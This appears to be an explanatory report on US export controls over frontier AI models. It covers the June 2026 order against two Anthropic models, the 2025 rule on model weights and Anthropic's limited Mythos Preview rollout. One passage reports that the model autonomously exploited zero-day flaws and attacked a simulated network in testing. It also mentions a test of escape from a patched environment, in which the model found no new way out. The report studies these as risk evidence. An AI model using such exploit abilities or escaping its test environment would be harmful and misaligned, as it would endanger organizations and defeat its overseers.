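# US export controls on foreign access to frontier AI models

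## What an export control is and how it can reach an AI model

In June 2026 the United States government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two AI models. Export controls are rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreigners. The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were versions of one model from the American company Anthropic. Fable had strong safeguards and was generally available, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to vetted users. On June 12, three days after their release, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Commerce allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying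 Fable 5* (2026).

The law firm HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Export controls were developed mainly for weapons parts, industrial goods and the know-how for making them. Many of the disputes since June arise because a model that people use over the internet fits these categories poorly.

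### The law and the office that runs it

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has given part of that power to the executive branch. For "dual-use" items, meaning civilian items that also have military uses, it currently does so through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiration date. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), and for the next 17 years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency.

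The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, implements the statute through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It also grants licenses and enforces the rules. BIS answers to the Commerce Secretary, who in 2026 was Howard Lutnick.

An exporter works through the EAR as a series of questions, starting with whether they cover the item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item in the United States, every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. They do not cover published information or published software. An item covered by the EAR may still not need a license, and most of the exporter's work is determining whether it does.

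The next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and each entry on it has an export control classification number. The most advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Items that fall under the EAR but aren't on the list are labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

Then the exporter looks at where the item is going. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a chip may need a license for some groups but not others. The most important group for AI is Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The buyer and the purpose also matter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government can refuse a license even for an unlisted item if it is headed for a military use or for an organization that works on weapons proliferation.

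If an export requires a license, an exception may still lift that requirement. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, eases exports to two tiers of low-risk destinations, with the upper tier eligible for more kinds of items. Export controls therefore used lists of favored countries well before there was one for AI.

An exporter that doesn't qualify for an exception applies for a license, and its chances depend heavily on the review policy. Officials need a reason to refuse under a presumption of approval, while under a presumption of denial the applicant has to persuade them to approve. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. Commerce must act on an application or refer it to other agencies within nine days. The State, Defense and Energy departments may review it, and any of them that makes no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disagreements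 go through up to three levels of committee. The whole process has a 90-day limit unless a department takes the case to the President, who has no deadline. If BIS refuses a license, it must give its legal grounds and tell the applicant what changes might make it reconsider.

### What counts as an export

All of this depends on the meaning of "export", which is broader in the EAR than in ordinary speech. Suppose a company in Texas owns a file of controlled chip designs.

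- **Export.** An engineer emails the file to a partner in the Netherlands. Any shipment or transmission out of the United States counts.
- **Reexport.** The Dutch partner forwards the file to a factory in Malaysia, so that it moves from one foreign country to another.
- **In-country transfer.** The Malaysian factory passes the file to a firm down the road. It has crossed no border, but it has a new end user, and a new end use would count as well.
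- **Deemed export.** The Texas company lets a Chinese citizen on its own staff read the file at a desk in Austin. In law that is an export to China.

The last of these, a "deemed export," is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. It counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Deemed exports are a small but routine part of the licensing system. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export license applications in 2019, about 4% of all the applications it received. About 44% of the deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals. A "deemed reexport" is the same kind of release in a foreign country, such as when the Dutch partner shows the file to a Brazilian employee.

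The concept of a deemed export explains how an export order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. When Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, he listed all the terms in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*: export, reexport, in-country transfer, deemed export and deemed reexport.

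### A letter to one company

Exporters usually learn of a new license requirement from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. But several sections of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) write to a single company and tell it that a particular item now needs a license. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. One of those sections, 744.22, which Commerce invoked in June 2026, lets BIS require a license by individual notice where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason for the requirement, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). BIS reviews license applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

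In the best-known earlier case, the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, by letter on August 26, 2022 that it needed a license to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, effective immediately. This became public because Nvidia had to warn its investors in a securities filing, which WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes. Mayer Brown (2022) cites Reuters reporting that Nvidia's rival AMD also received new restrictions. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, traced the Nvidia letter to a neighboring section of the EAR on military end uses and said that BIS rarely used such letters.

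General license requirements for advanced chips going to China followed on October 7. That November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) asked Commerce how it chose which firms got letters, and why some firms seemed to have carve-outs and grace periods that others lacked. HSF Kramer reports that Nvidia got further letters in 2025, and sees BIS using them more and more.

A letter binds only its recipient, and outsiders see the text only if someone releases or leaks it, whereas a published rule binds every company in the same position and can be read by anyone, including customers and competitors. Public comment often doesn't distinguish the two, because ECRA lets BIS issue a rule without it. In November 2026, for example, BIS issued *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* without prior notice or comment.

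Letters also need less review within the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but they do not have to approve the letter that imposes the license requirement. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Two Democrats and two Republicans had raised a similar concern on June 18, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other AI developers should expect letters from BIS, and whether Commerce would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control generally.

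### Who judges the model

BIS has long experience with chips and machine parts, but judging whether a language model can break into computer networks is a different skill. When House members pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This small center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests frontier models for the government. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company strengthened them in June, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

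Formally, CAISI does the assessments, BIS handles the licensing and the Secretary can sign the order, but in practice the White House has become more involved. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to co-manage the center, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) described a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). BIS does not always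 write its own rules. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing its November chip rule.

### Chips, weights and remote access

A government that wants to keep advanced AI from someone abroad can try to control the chips that run it, the model weights, or remote access to the finished model.

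Chips fit the old export rules best because they are physical objects that someone has to ship. BIS has been tightening controls on advanced chips since October 2022.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. They are harder to control than chips because a copy can be sent over a network and can't be recalled through licensing. The definitions of an export still apply, because weights are a file stored in a physical place. Sending them to a server in another country is a transmission out of the United States, just like emailing the chip designs. In a January 2025 rule that it never enforced, BIS gave the weights of some advanced models their own classification number, 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS removed the number in November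 2026. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download generally puts them outside the EAR.

Remote access is hard to fit under export controls because the model's weights never move. A user in Delhi types a question, computers in Virginia run the model, and an answer comes back. Under the EAR, a foreign person receives a "release" of technology or software by inspecting an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or by exchanging such material in speech or writing. Someone chatting with a model does not ordinarily see its code or weights. BIS had also told industry, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website when the June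 letter contradicted them. Whether the letter was lawful is a separate dispute.

The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network when the person and the item are in different places. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, argued in his office's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. He was targeting Chinese companies that rent American chips through cloud services because they cannot buy them. The bill was still pending at the end of June, when Mayer Brown wrote about the Anthropic letter.

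The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, covers rented chips by basing the license requirement on the chip and its end use. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys advanced American chips for local customers and later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The chips have not moved, but their end use has changed, so the operator needs a license for an in-country transfer. BIS will consider the application case by case.

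That works because the rule can apply to a controlled chip located abroad. When an American developer runs its model in an American data center and a user in Delhi asks it questions, only the answers leave the country, while the chips and the model's weights stay in the United States. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on what the user asked.

Export rules are also hard for a developer to apply, because they depend on people's location and citizenship, while the developer mostly sees accounts. That is why an order about foreigners took Fable and Mythos away from Americans too. But remote access is the easiest of the three to take back, because a developer can close off access to its own servers whenever it likes, whereas shipped chips and copied weights stay where they are. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced that same day that it was disabling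 both models for all its customers.

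## The 2025 rule on model weights and its list of partner countries

The United States first put AI models under export control in January 2025, seventeen months before the order against Anthropic. The control covered model weights but not remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it a week before President Biden left office, as part of a long rule that dealt mostly with chips. That rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is usually called the AI Diffusion rule.

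BIS never enforced the 2025 rule, and the Trump administration announced its repeal four months after BIS issued it. But writing the rule required BIS to state publicly which models it considered too dangerous to export freely and which countries it trusted with them, whereas the June 2026 letter only named two models.

### Which models needed a license

BIS focused on weights because a model's design and code produce only nonsense without them. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who gets the weights can keep the model forever and more easily remove its safeguards, such as those that stop it from helping with a chemical weapon. BIS concluded that even one leak could do extreme damage.

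The 2025 rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. Exporting these weights to any country, including Canada and Britain, required a license.

BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures if they emerged. It said it chose 10^26 as the threshold because the weights of smaller models were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers had comparable models, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above that threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

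A developer can estimate which side of the line a model falls on with a formula that BIS derived in a technical note. For each piece of training data, a simple network performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust itself. That makes six operations, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a short chunk of text. Take a model with 500 billion parameters:

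- **Trained on 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations. This is less than half the threshold, so the weights need no license under 4E091.
- **Trained on 40 trillion tokens:** 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The weights need a license.

The two models are the same size, but the second was trained on more text. It would have reached the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens.

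Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not. BIS also anticipated a workaround in which a developer uses most of its computation to train one model, then trains another for export on the first model's output, using less computation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. Suppose a fifth of the 15-trillion-token model's training used unpublished text generated by an older model whose weights were also unpublished, and the older model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The total would be at least 1.05 × 10^26, and the exporter would need a license.

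### Open weights and a line that could only rise

Since the EAR generally leave published material alone, the control did not apply to open-weight models. BIS knew of no open model above 10^26 operations at the time. It judged that the benefits of open models, for small companies and safety researchers among others, outweighed the risks for now. A company could also retrain an open model privately and export the result, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. (The preamble to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

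BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is freely available. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match using the best published methods, every closed model trained with fewer operations than that would be exempt. The exemption didn't depend on who published the open model, so a Chinese company could have removed the licensing requirement for weaker American models by releasing a strong enough open model.

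BIS specified that the threshold should not fall as algorithms improved, even though better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would have stayed outside the control even if it outperformed older models inside it. This seems like the weakest part of the design, at least for a rule meant to control dangerous capabilities.

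### What the rule left alone

BIS imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. It wanted to control where weights and large groups of chips were physically located, and it saw remote access as the safe way to share a model's benefits. Someone in Delhi could therefore still use any American model its developer offered there.

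BIS did consider the possibility of restricting this kind of access. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulations, includes the conditions for approved data centers abroad. Under these conditions, the centers could sell API access, and this would change only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

The rule also required no license for deemed exports, meaning releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, if the recipient was a permanent, regular employee of a company headquartered in the United States or a partner country. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at an American AI company, for example, could work directly with the weights without a license. The order of June 2026 covered remote users and Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those the 2025 rule had exempted.

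The older rule reached further in one respect, because it covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. A French company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed an American license to send its own weights to an Indian company.

### The partner countries

Most of the United States' closest allies could avoid the license requirement through an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the eligible countries, the United States and 18 others, in a supplement to the regulations. Ten of the 18 belonged to the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

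BIS said it chose places whose governments had measures to stop advanced technology from leaking and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It gave no reasons for choosing individual countries.

The list omitted India, Israel, the Gulf states, Poland and 16 other EU members. Some of these omissions seemed inconsistent with existing export policy, because India and Poland were both in the upper tier for Strategic Trade Authorization, the older exception for low-risk destinations. BIS specifically ruled out using that exception for model weights.

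The rule in effect created three groups of countries:

| Group | Large closed weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States and the 18 partners | No license for companies based there, if they store the weights securely | Generally no license, if the buyer certifies how it will use the chips |
| Everyone else without a US arms embargo, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states | Presumption of denial for companies based there | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, then denial |
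| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries with capped chip exports at about 120.

An Indian company faced the same presumption of denial for weights as a Chinese one. But some other companies could use the exception to store weights in India, while none could use it to store them in China. Eligibility depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so a French company could keep the weights of a controlled model at its data center in Mumbai, but an Indian company could not use the exception to keep them at its data center in Paris.

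The exception had strict security conditions. Weights had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights, to prevent anyone from copying them out. The operator also had to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data center and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

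The chip quotas had more immediate effects. BIS measured them in "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed. Each country in the middle group could receive up to 790 million points through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A country whose government gave the United States suitable security assurances could receive up to twice as much. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count against the quota.

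A company that wanted to build on a larger scale could apply to become a "validated end user", accepting security conditions and inspections in return for a separate allowance. The allowance started at about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS said it set these figures to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need. Companies in Bangalore or Abu Dhabi could build large AI systems, but BIS did not want them to train frontier models.

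A country's absence from the list probably mattered much less to people there who only wanted to use a model. Developers of the best closed models rarely give anyone the weights, and American cloud companies could have stored them in most unlisted countries and served local customers from there. But an Indian bank or an Emirati ministry could not easily have obtained its own copy, so it would have had to rely on a partner-country company that could cut off its access.

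### The objections and the case for the rule

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness by controlling technology that was already widely available. The European Commission also objected that day, arguing that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all of them should be able to buy American chips without limits. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the quotas. He named India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the friendly countries in the second tier, and warned that they would turn to China if they could not count on American supply.

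These objections were mainly about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) docket showed 67 public comments on the rule as a whole by mid-May.

When it issued the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that Chinese companies had evaded controls aimed only at China by buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It said a worldwide license requirement would let the government see who was buying and attach conditions. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI around the world. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it took account of allies' desire to share in the benefits. BIS also noted that the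 rule allowed ways around the quotas, and gave companies 120 days to comment and prepare before they had to comply.

The argument about leaks is a good reason to watch sales to third countries, but a weaker reason to cap Poland and not Spain. Without an explanation for each country, Polish officials could not know what they would have to change to get on the list. Smith's warning about China is hard to test because the quotas never took effect.

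### Repeal by announcement

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

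The announcement did not remove the license requirement for the weights of large closed models. The rule had already added that requirement to the EAR in January, and removing it required another published rule. Until then, exporters had only BIS's assurance that it would not apply the requirement. BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, a year and a half after the announcement.

The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. It would have been of little use for the letter's purpose, because it covered the export of weights, which Anthropic's foreign customers never received.

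BIS meanwhile made narrower changes to the chip controls. A rule of January 15, 2026 moved some chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review, provided the chips fell below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Buyers in China now had a better chance of getting a license for those chips than they would have had under the Diffusion rule. In November, BIS tightened other controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported license requirements for five additional countries, a far smaller step than the worldwide requirement of 2025.

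### From restriction to promotion

The Trump administration's main alternative was to sell more American AI abroad. Its AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025, described exports to allies as a way to keep them from depending on rivals. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave Commerce 90 days to set up an export program. Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program on the last day, October 21, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

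The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, runs the program, while BIS continues to license exports. The program supports "full-stack" packages, which combine the chips and servers, data systems, models, cybersecurity and cloud services a customer needs to run AI. Few companies make all of these, so they apply in groups called consortia. The program selects American sellers, unlike the Diffusion rule, which sorted foreign buyers into tiers.

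The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) called for proposals, which the department accepted from April 1 to June 30, 2026. The department received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

The US government endorses packages that its officials will offer to buyers around the world. The American AI Exports Program's website calls this catalog a "menu." According to the law firm Pillsbury, a selected package may receive priority help from US officials in promoting it, priority review of its export licenses, and referrals to federal lenders. A buyer can therefore hope for a faster licensing decision and perhaps a loan, as well as a single group of suppliers to deal with.

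Critics doubted that this would change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the program could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway, and urged the administration to use it as a tool of economic statecraft. It is too early to tell whether they were right, because Commerce chose the first packages only in November.

Commerce selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) adds that Salesforce is on the list, and uses a new name for the program in which "SI" stands for super intelligence. Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported that Commerce also planned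 a second route for companies already pursuing a specific foreign deal. These companies can form a consortium that covers only the parts the customer needs, and applications were due to open on November 30.

BIS still decides whether to grant a license when an application gets priority review. On June 12, Commerce barred foreigners from using two American models while it was in the last weeks of collecting proposals to sell American models abroad.

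## Staged release to named partners, April to June 2026

Anthropic restricted foreign access to its own models well before the government did. Its terms of service exclude certain countries, and companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use its commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Some Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the ban to companies controlled from an excluded country, wherever they operate. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

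Anthropic justified the ban by saying that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or work with intelligence services. It also worried about distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's output. In the same announcement, it called for strong export controls. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the ban as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, though Anthropic had already closed its services to companies based there.

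These limits depend on where a customer is and who owns it, so a Chinese citizen working for a German company in Berlin could still use Claude. The June 2026 order, by contrast, applied to every foreign national.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided not to release it to the public. In testing, without human help, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. That ability can help defenders fix flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

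Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos Preview received 50 types of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and had to turn one into a working attack that copied a secret file. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited such flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, although nearly all its successes used the same two bugs and the testers had removed some of the browser's defenses. In another test, run by outside testers, it was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours.

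That network had weak security and nobody actively defending it. The model failed to complete a similar attack on simulated industrial systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched test environment. These simulations are stronger evidence of danger to poorly defended organizations than to well-defended ones. The zero-days are more worrying, because even careful organizations run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else.

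Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back. It noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the launch that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

### The first 50 partners

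Anthropic instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic. Three run large cloud businesses (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), three make devices or chips (Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom), and three sell networking or security products (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations, not named there, also got access. Partners reached the model over the internet, through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover partners' use.

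Nearly all the first partners were American. For some time, the only known user outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*.

The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. They could have it search their code for flaws, write patches, check new software before release, or simulate an attack on their own systems. Anthropic monitored this use with classifiers, automated systems that flag possible misuse, in three categories:

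- **Prohibited uses**, such as developing a computer worm, which almost never have an innocent purpose.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as writing an exploit, which defenders sometimes need to do but which could cause serious harm.
- **Ordinary dual uses**, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which are usually harmless.

The classifiers did not block anything, even in the first category, because Anthropic wanted defenders to work freely. To prevent misuse, it therefore relied mostly on choosing the right partners and monitoring what they did.

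Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 update, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

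Outsiders can't easily check the 10,000 figure, because the software industry usually keeps a new flaw secret for up to 90 days while people fix it. Anthropic published more detail on a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. About 9% were not real flaws, 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated, and 62% were as serious as estimated. If partners counted unreviewed flaws, their total may be too high by a similar proportion, but it would still be in the thousands.

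Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the open-source projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the totals in early June at 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed and 97 fixed.

A bank outside the program would benefit from fixes to the widely used software it ran, but it could not use Mythos Preview to check its own code. The Financial Times reported that banks, regulators and governments around the world lobbied for access or at least a briefing.

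### The White House and the next partners

Anthropic was on bad terms with part of the US government when it launched Glasswing. In March the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *Blacklisted AI company Anthropic, White House ease tensions ahead of IPO* (2026). Other officials wanted the new model anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles on April 17, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Treasury and other agencies were interested in getting access. The National Security Agency was already using it. US officials had also urged that several more American banks test the model, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting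 Access?*

In late April, Anthropic planned to add roughly 70 partner organizations of its own choosing, for a total of about 120. An anonymous administration official told Bloomberg that the White House opposed the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The White House objected on security grounds, since more users meant more chances for misuse, and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power. White House adviser David Sacks and other officials believed the company had less than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and called its talks with the government about adding partners "collaborative," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

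Japan's experience suggests that US officials helped decide which foreigners got access to Mythos. On May 13, Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) relayed a Nikkei report that Japan's three largest banks would soon have the model, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had probably told them so at a meeting in Japan the day before. Nine days later, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said publicly that Bessent had informed her of plans to give the model to the Japanese government and Japanese companies, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026).

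The evidence on the European Union is more mixed. In mid-May the EU still had no access to Mythos, although OpenAI had shared a cybersecurity model with EU authorities days earlier, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). The trade site TeckNexus claimed in *Anthropic Mythos Model* that the European Commission needed US permission. Anthropic offered access at the end of May, after Commission officials had visited San Francisco. But the Commission spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) credited "strong bilateral co-operation" with the company and did not mention Washington. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still negotiating conditions at that point, including how much Anthropic would see of the EU's own systems.

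On June 2, about five weeks after the White House objected to 70 new partners, Anthropic announced about 150. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes "several weeks of close collaboration" with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The company did not mention a formal approval or explain what had happened to the objection. It had no license to apply for, since BIS was not yet treating remote use of a model as an export. Still, Anthropic probably would not have added this many partners if the White House had still been firmly opposed. I would call that an informal clearance, at least for foreign partners, though the public evidence is circumstantial.

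### Who got in on June 2

The new organizations were based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic published no list of either the countries or the organizations, so what the public knows comes mostly from the press. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, named 14 countries:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland
- **Asia and the Pacific:** India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand
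- **North America:** Canada

Twelve of the 14, all but India and Switzerland, were also among the 18 partner countries in the 2025 rule on model weights. Britain, another of the 18, already had access through its AI Security Institute. The other five, Ireland, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Taiwan, were not on the newspaper's list, which may be incomplete.

The named organizations included the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, the American login-security company Okta, and three firms that much of the financial system relies on: Euroclear, Swift and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. NATO and ENISA were also on the list. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, also named the Indian companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services and the Indian government's cyber-response agency, CERT-In.

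Anthropic chose partners by the damage that an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors whose software other organizations depend on, and the group included more power, water, healthcare and communications organizations than the first group did. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favors big suppliers. A small country's water company would struggle to meet a threshold of 100 million people, however badly an attack would hurt its customers.

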